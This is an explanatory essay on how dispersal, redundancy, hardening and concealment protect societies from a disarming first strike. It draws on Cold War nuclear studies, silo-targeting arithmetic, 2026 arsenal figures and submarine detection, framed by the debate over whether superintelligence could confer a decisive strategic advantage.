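# Dispersal, redundancy and hardening as defenses of complex societies against a single blow

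## What a single blow would have to destroy

Dispersal, redundancy and hardening are ways to keep any single attack from destroying everything a society depends on. Governments spread missiles across wide stretches of country, keep submarines at sea, bury command posts and settle in advance who takes over when a leader dies. Much of the protection is unplanned. Farms, workshops, power stations and hospitals are scattered because people are, and many of these sites can do each other's work. To defeat such a society in one blow, an attacker has to overcome nearly all of this protection at once. Could a single technology, used once, do that to a state, or to a world with submarines, bunkers, millions of workshops and eight billion people?

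Nuclear strategists have worked on a narrower form of this question since the early Cold War. The question has returned in the debate on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a worry among some analysts that such a system could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. It also reports the reply of the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The fear can do harm even if it is groundless, since a state that expects a first strike may be quick to fire in a crisis.

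In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This definition describes an outcome but doesn't specify what the leader would have to destroy to achieve it. Later writers have tried to be more precise. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents, which is a very strong requirement. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, requires the ability, and a plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative. A technology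 that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might be far from sufficient today. Much of the difference between then and now is in how much there is to destroy and how well it is protected.

### Five kinds of protection

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations* groups dispersal, redundancy and hardening under passive defense, which covers everything a force does, without using lethal weapons, to make an air attack less effective or to recover from it.

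The first step is concealment, which means keeping an attacker from knowing where an asset is by hiding it, moving it or setting out decoys. Dispersal means spreading assets over many places so that no one strike reaches them all, as a farmer plants in several valleys so that one hailstorm doesn't destroy the whole crop. Redundancy means having several assets that can do the same job, so that the function continues if some are lost. Hardening means making an asset able to withstand an attack that reaches it. Reconstitution means repairing, replacing or regaining access to what was lost.

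Dispersal and redundancy are easy to confuse. Two spare wheels in the same trunk are redundant but not dispersed, so a thief who takes the car takes both. An orchestra whose players live all over a city is well dispersed, but if it has only one harpist, it has no one to replace that player.

According to the Air Force doctrine, primitive air defenses may be harder to defeat than advanced ones because they are more widely distributed and easier to hide. The doctrine recommends disabling a complex defense network by attacking the larger system it depends on.

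Unlike the other measures, reconstitution needs time after the attack. The doctrine's example is the Battle of Britain in 1940, when Hitler turned the German air force from attacking the Royal Air Force to bombing cities, which gave the British squadrons time to rebuild. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who commanded the fighters, judged them stronger at the end of the battle than at the beginning. If an attacker uses a weapon only once and does not follow it up, the survivors have whatever time they need, so the blow must leave them very little to rebuild from.

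### Disarming, subduing, exterminating

How much an attacker must destroy depends on the goal. Disarming a society means removing its ability to hit back, subduing it means making the survivors obey and keep obeying, and exterminating it means killing everyone. Achieving one of these does not ensure the others. A disarmed country can still refuse orders, hide its engineers and rearm. A disease that killed nearly everyone on land could leave submarine crews alive at sea with all their missiles.

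A society's residual capacity is what it can still do after the blow. This also takes different forms, one of which is retaliation. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than cities, and strategists call it a disarming first strike if it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in a way that matters. Decapitation means killing or cutting off the enemy's leaders to paralyze the state or its forces.

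pimpale sets out what retaliation requires: leaders who are able and willing to order it, weapons that can still fly, and an attacker whom the result would hurt. An attacker has to break at least one of these conditions. Shelters and missile defenses work on the last of them, as does a ruler's indifference to the deaths of his own people. Short of that, a handful of surviving warheads may be enough to make the attack a bad bargain, because each could destroy much of a city. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accordingly makes it a condition of any decisive military advantage from superintelligence that it undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

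Recovery is the other form of residual capacity. Launching a missile that is already in its tube takes an order and a crew to carry it out. A machine shop that is to run next year needs machinists, electricity, steel, food for the machinists' families, and some authority that can decide who gets the electricity. Recovery therefore depends on having people, skills, food and organization together, and plentiful steel can't make up for missing food. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. Such a weapon would badly damage the state's ability to recover while barely affecting its ability to retaliate.

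Subduing a society is in some ways the hardest aim. The EA Forum entry notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. The early Cold War offers a partial test, since only the United States then had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. According to pimpale, several American hawks wanted a preventive war, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower balked at the expected number of dead. American leaders had little nuclear retaliation to fear, but they still found no acceptable way to use the monopoly to rule the Soviet Union.

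### Counting the survivors

An attack is less likely to destroy every target when there are more of them. Suppose it destroys each of N targets with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is then N(1 − p), and the probability that nothing survives is p^N.

An attack that independently destroys each of 200 targets with probability 0.98 leaves 4 survivors on average. The chance that it leaves none is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, and the chance that it leaves at least two is about 91%. To have a 90% chance of leaving none, the attacker would need to destroy each target with a probability of about 0.9995 (the 200th root of 0.9), which means cutting the failure rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1,900.

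| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance of none, if independent | Chance of none, with a 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | under one in a billion | 10% |
| 0.98 | 4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 0.995 | 1 | 37% | 43% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.9995 | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |

(The discussion of shared causes below uses the last column.) When p is close to 1, the chance that no target survives depends almost entirely on the average number of survivors, which the attacker has to reduce to about a tenth of one target. If the defender doubles the number of targets, the attacker has to halve the failure rate to keep the same chance of destroying them all.

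What this does to an attacker's reckoning appears in a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the whole arsenal, V the value of winning to the attacker, D the damage from retaliation if the strike falls short, and I the cost of making the attempt. Attacking is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, against roughly zero for waiting. The two are equal when

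V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

and the attacker gains by striking only if the prize is worth more than V*. Now put p^N in place of π and leave out I. With 200 targets and p at 0.98, the prize has to be worth about 56 times the damage of retaliation. With a 90% chance of total success, a prize worth one ninth of that damage is enough. (For the race to build advanced AI, the same paper assumes that the loser has no second strike at all, which is the very point in dispute.) The formula is crude in one respect, since it counts four surviving missiles as heavily as two hundred. A missile defense that could never stop two hundred might stop four, so an attacker also has reason to care about the average.

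Recovery depends on the share of a system that survives and whether the surviving pieces can work together, so the chance that a blow leaves none is the wrong thing to calculate. Four surviving power stations out of 200 are 2% of a country's supply, even though four surviving missiles out of 200 may be enough to deter.

Extermination, by contrast, would require killing nearly everyone. If something killed each of eight billion people independently with probability 0.98, 160 million would survive. At 0.9995, 4 million would. But the deaths would not be independent. People who survived the weapon might starve together when the harvest failed, while everyone on a remote island might live.

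### One cause, many losses

Dependence of this kind is the weak point of the calculation. Engineers who study nuclear power plants call this common-cause failure, in which one cause disables many assets together, so that their number gives no protection. A plant may have several emergency generators, any one of which would be enough, and lose them all to the same fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in a set of teaching slides titled *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on the problem. But according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, such failures have occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that rely on redundancy.

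The arithmetic changes sharply. Let c be the probability that one shared cause disables everything. If it does not strike, which has probability 1 − c, the targets face the attack independently as before. The chance that nothing survives is now

c + (1 − c)p^N

With 200 targets, p at 0.98 and c at 0.1, the chance of total loss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0176, or about 12%. The average number of survivors falls only from 4 to 3.6, but total loss becomes more than six times as likely. In the formula for a first strike, the prize needed to justify attacking drops from 56 times the damage of retaliation to less than 8 times.

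Adding assets of the same kind barely reduces this risk, but adding a different kind can reduce it substantially. With 400 targets instead of 200, the chance of total loss falls only from 12% to 10%, and further copies can never take it below c. If the defender instead adds 200 assets of another kind that do the same job, they may also have a 10% chance of failing through a shared weakness, but one unrelated to that of the original 200. Both groups must then fail completely for the loss to be total, and the chance of that is about 1.3%. Splitting the original 200 into two unrelated kinds of 100 each, with no additional assets, lowers the chance from 12% to about 5%.

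The attacker can also face a shared cause of failure, since a weapon never used at full scale may contain one flaw that spoils every part of the attack. If the chance of such a flaw is 10%, an attacker who estimated a 90% chance of leaving no survivors without accounting for it has about an 81% chance.

A defender's harder task is to know whether two things are truly different. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has argued about this with plant operators for years. Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), which sets out its position, quotes a 1975 reactor safety study that traced shared failures to "a common property, a common process, a common environment, or a common external event." For a group of launchers, these might be a part they all contain, a single firm that services them all, a flood plain they all stand on, or an earthquake. Hidden sites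 also share a weakness if anyone keeps a list of their locations.

After one machine fails, operators often try to show that identical machines are safe by testing them or by comparing springs, switches and valve stems in search of a difference. The NRC does not accept a successful test as proof, and it objects that comparing small parts often misses the cause that matters, which may be a poor maintenance program that affects every machine in the plant. In the same document, it warns about dependence on shared support systems, since equipment with no parts in common can still need the same supply. Nuclear forces have a similar dependence. A missile submarine and a bomber share almost no components, and no single weapon is likely to destroy both, but their crews may be waiting for an order from the same few people.

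## Calculations of a disarming nuclear first strike

In the early 1950s, nearly all of the United States' nuclear striking power was in bombers, kept on airfields whose locations were not secret. In the summer of 1951, RAND, a research organization working for the U.S. Air Force, began studying how much of that force would survive an atomic attack.

### Bombers on the ground

The Air Force was then planning for 1956, when most of its bombers, including some 1,600 medium-range B-47s, would be kept on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. In war, the medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases much closer to their targets. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, calculated that a single Soviet raid with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85% of the medium bombers in the United States if warning came too late. With adequate warning,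 the loss fell below 20% because the aircraft and their crews would have left. Without it, the Air Force would have needed more than three times as many bombers for the same number to survive.

The overseas bases were more vulnerable. Five-sixths of them lay within 100 miles of the sea, where submarines could approach, and most would get too little warning to evacuate. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly to refuel, so that each aircraft would spend very little time on them. They also wanted unidentified aircraft on the radar to trigger an evacuation automatically, even if this caused two or three needless evacuations a year, since bombers could return after a false alarm.

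Dispersal helped less than its advocates hoped. When added to evacuation, operating the bombers from more airfields tended to cost more than the aircraft it saved were worth, and as a substitute for evacuation it relied too heavily on the Soviet Union having few bombs to spare. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and that a missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would spend at least ten dollars for each dollar the attacker spent.

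Wohlstetter was arguing against a common view that any nuclear arsenal deters. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten bombers stood at ten different places, in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million. What deters is the ability to strike second, and for this a force has to clear six hurdles:

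1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get past the defenses;
6. destroy targets that may have shelters.

A force with an 80% chance at each of the last five would deliver only a third of its weapons.

Keeping bombers in the air protects them from a first strike but is very expensive. Wohlstetter reported that American bombers averaged 31 hours in the air a month, or about 4% of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people had believed that a third of the bombers were always flying and ready for combat. Keeping bombers on alert on the ground was cheaper but required warning of an attack, and long-range missiles were about to cut the warning time from hours to minutes. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, had already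 concluded that the bomber defenses of the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against such missiles.

Parked bombers are still vulnerable, and an attacker no longer needs nuclear weapons to destroy them. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from container trucks parked nearby. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) names five target bases, one of which, Ukrainka, escaped because the munitions meant for it exploded on the way. Ukrainian officials claimed 41 aircraft, according to CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025). OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, could confirm 12 bombers destroyed or damaged, nearly 10% of the striking power of Russia's long-range aviation. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometers from Ukraine, but the distance gave no warning because trucks had carried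 the drones most of the way.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, count seven Tu-95 heavy bombers destroyed in the raid, from a heavy-bomber fleet that now numbers about 60. Russia has since scattered its Tu-160s, the other heavy bomber type, but has gathered most of its Tu-95s at Ukrainka. They are farther from Ukraine there, but more of them are exposed to any attacker who can reach that one base. The raid did little to reduce Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because bomber bases hold only about 200 of its 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and the rest are on missiles.

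### The secret war games

From the mid-1950s, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and highly secret body of the National Security Council, calculated each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (National Security Archive, 2014) summarizes most of the subcommittee's reports from 1957 to 1963. All but the last two of these reports assumed that the Soviet Union attacked first.

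| Report | Imagined war | American dead | Dead on the other side | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1960, several Soviet attacks | 46 million with air defenses ready, otherwise up to 85 million | no figure in the summary | both countries devastated |
| 1958 | 1961, Soviet surprise attack | 50 million | 196 million across the Soviet bloc and China | balance of strength favors the U.S. |
| 1959 | 1962, U.S. forces on high alert | 60 million within a year | 96 million Soviet citizens | greater losses for the USSR |
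| 1961 | 1963, Soviet surprise attack | 48 to 71 million | 143 million in the USSR and China | damage almost beyond assessment |
| 1962 | 1965, each side first in turn | many millions | many millions | net balance favors the U.S. |
| 1963 | 1964 to 1968, each side first in turn | 63 million in 1964 if the U.S. strikes first, 93 million if it doesn't | about 140 million Soviet citizens | very severe damage to both |

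The result here also depended heavily on warning. In the 1957 report, the Soviet attack opened with smuggled bombs exploding in New York and Washington. The explosions alerted the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers, and enough bombers took off to leave the Soviet Union unable to deliver another nuclear attack.

A favorable "balance" in these reports meant that the United States would have more weapons and industry left than its enemy. The balance could be favorable even if 50 million of 179 million Americans died. In 1994 the economist James Galbraith read the record of the July 1961 briefing as evidence of a plan to strike first in 1963. The National Security Archive rejects this reading, because the briefing analyzed a Soviet surprise attack and other offices drew up the war plans. American planners did consider striking first if they learned that an attack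 was coming, and the subcommittee gamed such strikes in 1962 and 1963.

The final annual study, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), is the most useful for judging a disarming strike because it models a war between the same forces with each side striking first. A Soviet first strike in 1964 lands 409 weapons on the United States, compared with 108 when the United States strikes first and destroys much of the Soviet force. Striking first therefore cuts the number of Soviet weapons that land by about three-quarters, but it cuts American deaths by only a third, from 93 million to 63 million. One reason is that the Soviet planners in the game use some weapons on American bases when they strike first, but aim at cities when they retaliate with a reduced force.

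The subcommittee then modeled a version of a 1968 war with assumptions that heavily favored the United States. American missiles destroy 99% of the known unprotected Soviet missiles and 98% of the known hardened ones. Air defenses stop 95% of the bombs and missiles that aircraft carry, 23 cities have missile defenses strong enough that the Soviet Union doesn't fire at them directly, and 34 million people have blast shelters. The Soviet Union still lands 106 weapons in reply, killing 51 million Americans. Submarines deliver 29% of the explosive power, and the rest comes from aircraft and from land-based missiles that the Americans had not found or not destroyed.

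These results also favored the attacker because the rules forbade both sides to fire missiles until an enemy weapon had exploded on their soil. The estimates of deaths from blast and fallout were very uncertain, but even if they were ten times too high, more than five million people would die in the favorable case. President Kennedy concluded in September 1963 that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate."

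The Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had come to much the same view almost three years earlier. Its December 1960 report, WSEG-50, compared the bombers and missiles the United States expected to have between 1964 and 1967. Colonel Chapla sent the summary to the White House (Chapla 1961, *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31*). The group assumed that an American first strike could find and destroy 90% of the Soviet Union's fixed missile sites. Even then, more than 75% of Americans would die without shelters or other protection, unless the Soviet Union neglected to build mobile missiles, missile submarines and missiles that could launch on warning. The group concluded that both countries could keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralize "without a major technological breakthrough."

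The report's findings suggest that a breakthrough would have to include both missile defense and a way to assess damage. The group said a missile defense that worked despite countermeasures would bring a country well on the way to superiority. It also found that American forces would have almost no means of learning what their first attack had destroyed. An attacker who can't tell full silos from empty or wrecked ones wastes part of any second attack, while the other side has time to fire its surviving missiles.

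WSEG-50 also found that the new Minuteman missiles could fail from a common cause, the loss of the underground centers from which crews controlled them remotely. Under certain conditions, an attacker could neutralize the missiles more easily by hitting these centers than by hitting the silos. Higher commanders were similarly vulnerable because they relied on a few protected headquarters.

### A possible window in 1961

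WSEG-50 described the mid-1960s, but in 1961 the Soviet Union was much weaker. In June, American intelligence estimated that it had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By late September, better satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. Soviet bombers were kept at a limited number of airfields, and few missile submarines were in position to fire at the United States.

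That September, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen sent General Maxwell Taylor a study of a limited first strike. The existing war plan called for a massive attack on military targets and cities together, which would have killed more than half the Soviet population. Kaysen proposed that a small number of bombers fly in low on scattered routes and attack only the bomber bases and missile sites, at fewer than a hundred aim points. He estimated that this would kill fewer than a million Soviets, and thought it had a fair chance of substantial success.

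This is good evidence that a well-informed official thought the whole Soviet intercontinental force was small enough to attack, but weaker evidence that the attack would have worked. The Air Force had not trained crews for such a raid, and the plan relied on Soviet radar failing to detect the planes. A handful of surviving bombers or missiles could have destroyed several American cities. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, who interviewed participants for his 1983 book *The Wizards of Armageddon*, the estimates of American deaths ran from a few million to more than ten million. The Soviet Union also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles and many bombers that could reach Western Europe, so America's allies could have suffered even if the American strike had succeeded.

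Several of Kennedy's advisers were appalled, Kaplan reports, and Kennedy did not order the strike. The objections were partly moral, but the political calculation also went against it. The United States wanted to keep its access to West Berlin, and in October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement. In the previous section's formula, the prize was small and the damage from a partial failure was huge. An attacker must also recognize an enemy's temporary weakness while it lasts. For most of the summer, American officials had believed that the Soviet Union had several times as many missiles as it did, and by the time they knew better, it was building more.

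### Two warheads for each silo

Once both sides had put missiles in underground concrete silos, analysts could calculate the result of an attack with a short formula. It needs two distances. The lethal radius is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly around the silo in a bell-shaped pattern, a warhead that arrives and explodes destroys it with probability

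1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When a warhead's lethal radius equals its CEP, the probability that it destroys the silo is one half, by the definition of CEP. With a lethal radius of twice the CEP, the probability rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. If 20% of missiles fail to launch or break down on the way, it falls to 0.75. Aiming a second, independent warhead at each silo raises the probability that at least one succeeds to 1 − 0.25², or about 0.94. Against 400 silos, this attack uses 800 warheads and leaves an average of 25 missiles.

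| Lethal radius divided by CEP | Chance for one warhead, at 80% reliability | Survivors of 400: one warhead each | Two each | Four each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 240 | 144 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 100 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 80 | 16 | 0.6 |

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power, because the lethal radius grows only with about the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect as making the bomb eight times as powerful. Beyond a certain point, though, better accuracy helps little. Raising the ratio of lethal radius to CEP from 2 to 4 makes nearly every arriving warhead lethal, but with two warheads per silo it lowers the number of surviving silos only from 25 to 16. Nearly all of those 16 survive because 20% of warheads never arrive. An attacker who can see which missiles failed and quickly send replacements can partly overcome this limit.

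The attacker in the middle row needs six warheads per silo, or 2,400 in all, for a 90% chance of destroying all 400. Even that calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. The blast and debris from one warhead can destroy another on its way to the same silo, a problem that planners call fratricide. Two warheads can also miss for a shared reason, such as a wrong position for the silo on the attacker's map. WSEG-50 assumed that map errors were negligible compared with the CEP. If they weren't, all the warheads aimed at a silo would scatter around the wrong point, and adding a third or fourth would help much less than the formula predicts.

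The formula also leaves out nuclear forces outside silos, such as missile submarines at sea and mobile launchers away from their garrisons, which an attacker has to find before accuracy matters.

### An American strike on Russia, as modeled in 2006

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's nuclear forces shrank and spent less time on patrol, while American missiles became more accurate. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* and a shorter article in *Foreign Affairs* that the age of mutual deterrence was ending. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first.) They modeled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range forces and found a good chance that it would destroy every bomber base, submarine and ICBM.

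Lieber and Press assigned several warheads to each target in their model and used ordinary estimates of reliability and accuracy. The modeled strike still succeeded if American weapons were 20% less accurate than they had assumed, if only 70% of the weapons worked, or if Russian silos were 50% harder. These tests suggest that a few imperfect missiles would not change the result.

The scenario depended more heavily on the alert level of Russia's forces. Lieber and Press assumed a peacetime level, with submarines in port, mobile missiles in their garrisons and bombers on their bases. They had reason to, since Russian submarines had rarely gone on patrol in the preceding years. They also argued that, because of gaps in Russia's warning network, its leaders would not know about missiles fired from American submarines in the Pacific until the warheads exploded. But a Delta IV submarine, a type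 that Russia still operates, can carry 16 missiles with up to four warheads each. If one had been at sea and escaped, Russia would have kept up to 64 warheads, however accurate the attack on its silos.

The critics focused on whether the calculated strike was a usable option. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputed that the decline of those forces had given the United States a reliable first-strike capability. Peter Flory, then an assistant secretary of defense, denied that the United States was seeking such a capability. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and Chen Yali argued that uncertainty about the outcome would itself deter a leader from attempting a strike.

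Lieber and Press had a good reply to the argument about motives, because a Russian planner has to consider what American weapons can do as well as what American officials intend. Their model is less convincing as a forecast of a real attack. A crisis serious enough to make a president consider a first strike would also give Russia a reason to send out its submarines and mobile launchers. The formula for silos also omits the chance of surprise. If an attack needed complete surprise to work and had a 70% chance of achieving it, even perfect weapons could not raise the chance of success above 70%.

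### Launching before the warheads land

A country can also keep its missiles from being destroyed in their silos by firing them while the attacking missiles are still in flight, which is called launch on warning. Satellites or radars detect the attack, officers judge whether it is real, and leaders must decide whether to launch before the first warheads arrive.

WSEG-50 estimated that the radars then under construction would give 10 to 30 minutes of warning of a large missile attack by the shortest route. By the 1970s, American satellites provided about 25 minutes, according to the National Security Archive. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner, and WSEG-50 predicted that the systems then planned would give no warning of such an attack.

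Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying every missile if the victim waits, but there is a 20% chance that the victim launches before the missiles are hit. The attacker's chance of success falls to 72%. Under the earlier formula for a first strike, the prize that would justify attacking rises from one ninth to nearly two fifths of the damage from retaliation. The victim gains this protection without building any new missiles, and the attacker cannot be sure beforehand whether the victim will order a launch.

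Launching missiles on warning of an attack risks starting a war by mistake. Bombers sent up on a false alarm can be called back. Wohlstetter pointed out that a missile has no equally dependable means of recall, and thought that leaders would therefore wait for much clearer evidence before firing. In November 1979 a training program running on the computers of the North American air defense command showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of one. If such an alarm occurred once every ten years, and leaders launched in response to one in a hundred, the chance of an accidental war over fifty years would be about 5%. A country whose missiles are all in known silos has a strong reason to fire before they are hit, but it could wait if some of them were hidden.

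Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia keeps its silo-based and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Under its official 2024 policy, Russia could use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data on a ballistic missile attack against itself or its allies. The policy does not commit Russia's leaders to launch, but an attacker has to plan for the possibility that they would.

### The arsenals in 2026

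The United States and Russia each have about 1,770 deployed nuclear warheads, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues put the Russian figure slightly higher. They assign 892 of Russia's deployed warheads to land-based missiles, 704 to submarines and the remaining 200 or so to bomber bases. Russia has about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs, some in silos and some on mobile launchers. If all of them were in silos and the odds were the same as in the worked example, attacking each with six warheads would take 1,944, more than the United States deploys. That attack would not hit the submarines, the bombers or any other target in Russia.

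New START, the last treaty limiting these forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* explains. Russia offered to keep to the central limits if the United States did, but Washington rejected the offer. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday," according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

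President Trump wants a treaty that includes China, which has resisted joining (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

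The end of the treaty affects what each side can know about the other's forces, as well as what it can build. Russia last released treaty data on its forces in September 2022, and Kristensen and colleagues expect outside estimates to become less reliable. An attacker planning to destroy an entire nuclear force needs better information than an arms controller does, because missing one regiment can make the plan fail.

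Both countries could also load stored warheads onto missiles and bombers they already have. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%, within hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for ICBMs. Extra warheads would let an attacker aim more at each silo, but loading them onto a defender's silo-based missiles would make those silos better targets. Russia's 40 or so aging SS-18 missiles can together carry up to 400 warheads, so an attacker could destroy as many as ten warheads by using two on a single silo.

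## Ballistic-missile submarines at sea

Ballistic-missile submarines are nuclear-powered vessels that can fire long-range missiles from underwater. Their reactors need no air, so they can stay submerged for months. A nuclear explosion nearby would wreck a submarine on patrol, but an attacker must first find it. Missile silos are easy to find and rely instead on being hard to destroy. A country with even one submarine hidden at sea can still retaliate after losing every silo, bomber and mobile launcher on land.

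### At sea and in port

Six countries operate ballistic-missile submarines, and the counts in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) add up to 44 boats. The table also draws on *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and, for Russia, on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

| Country | Boats | Normally at sea | Missiles per boat | Warheads on one armed boat |
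|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 | 20 | about 90 |
| Russia | 13 | no firm public figure | 16 | about 64 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 1 | up to 16 | about 40 |
| France | 4 | at least 1 | 16 | about 80 |
| China | 6, perhaps 8 | 1, with gaps | 12 | about 12 |
| India | 3 | 1 at times | varies | about 12 |

(The Russian warhead figure divides some 704 deployed warheads among the 11 boats not in long refits.)

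American submarines carry about 970 of the country's 1,770 deployed warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that four or five of the eight to ten boats at sea are on "hard alert," meaning they are in their assigned areas and within range of their targets. The Federation of American Scientists earlier estimated that such a boat could launch 15 minutes after receiving an order. The others are in transit, training or visiting ports, and could reach full alert within hours or days.

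The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* describes all eight to ten as on patrol, but the patrol records suggest fewer. The navy now makes 30 to 36 patrols a year, lasting 77 days on average, which works out at six to eight boats on patrol on a typical day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declining Deterrent Patrols Indicate Too Many SSBNs* found a similar gap in earlier years, with more boats at sea than on patrol. (SSBN is the navy's abbreviation for these submarines.)

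A submarine in port has almost none of the protection it has at sea. Satellites can photograph it, and one warhead could destroy several boats at neighboring piers. On March 8, 2026, satellite images showed four Chinese missile submarines at the Longpo base on Hainan Island and two at a northern shipyard. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), these six were the entire fleet. But Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, thinks China has almost certainly launched a seventh and an eighth. If so, an attacker who destroyed the six boats in the images might have left two more, with 24 missiles between them. Longpo also has a tunnel that lets submarines enter the mountain, out of sight of satellites.

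A large submarine fleet can lose its concealment without any advance in detection if its boats stay in port, as Russia's largely did after the Cold War. Soviet missile submarines made 50 to 100 patrols a year in the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*. Russian boats made none in 2002 and only three in 2005. Lieber and Press modeled this fleet in port in their 2006 study of an American first strike.

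Britain has a small fleet but always keeps a submarine at sea. It has no land-based nuclear missiles or nuclear bombers, so its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack depends on that submarine. Keeping one at sea has become harder as the fleet ages. Kristensen and Korda report that patrols have grown from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years, which may have contributed to accidents and operating errors. Retaliation also requires a crew that can receive the order to fire and a missile that works, and Britain has not completed a successful test launch of its Trident missile in more than a decade.

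### Why detection depends on sound

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves over short distances, so radar can't reach a submerged boat. Sound travels much farther. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and nuclear deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that navies therefore rely mainly on listening, and that only low-frequency sound carries a long way.

Sound rarely travels in a straight line underwater, even at low frequencies. It bends toward water where it moves more slowly, and its speed changes with temperature and pressure. Warm water lying over cold can bend sound downward and leave a shadow zone, where a ship's sonar may miss a nearby submarine. In much of the ocean, sound is slowest at a depth of about a kilometer. Low tones trapped around that depth can cross an ocean basin, so a navy may detect a submarine hundreds of kilometers away even when it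 misses one nearby.

Waves, rain, sea life and merchant ships add background noise. Winter-Levy notes that commercial shipping is making the oceans louder while submarines are getting quieter. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

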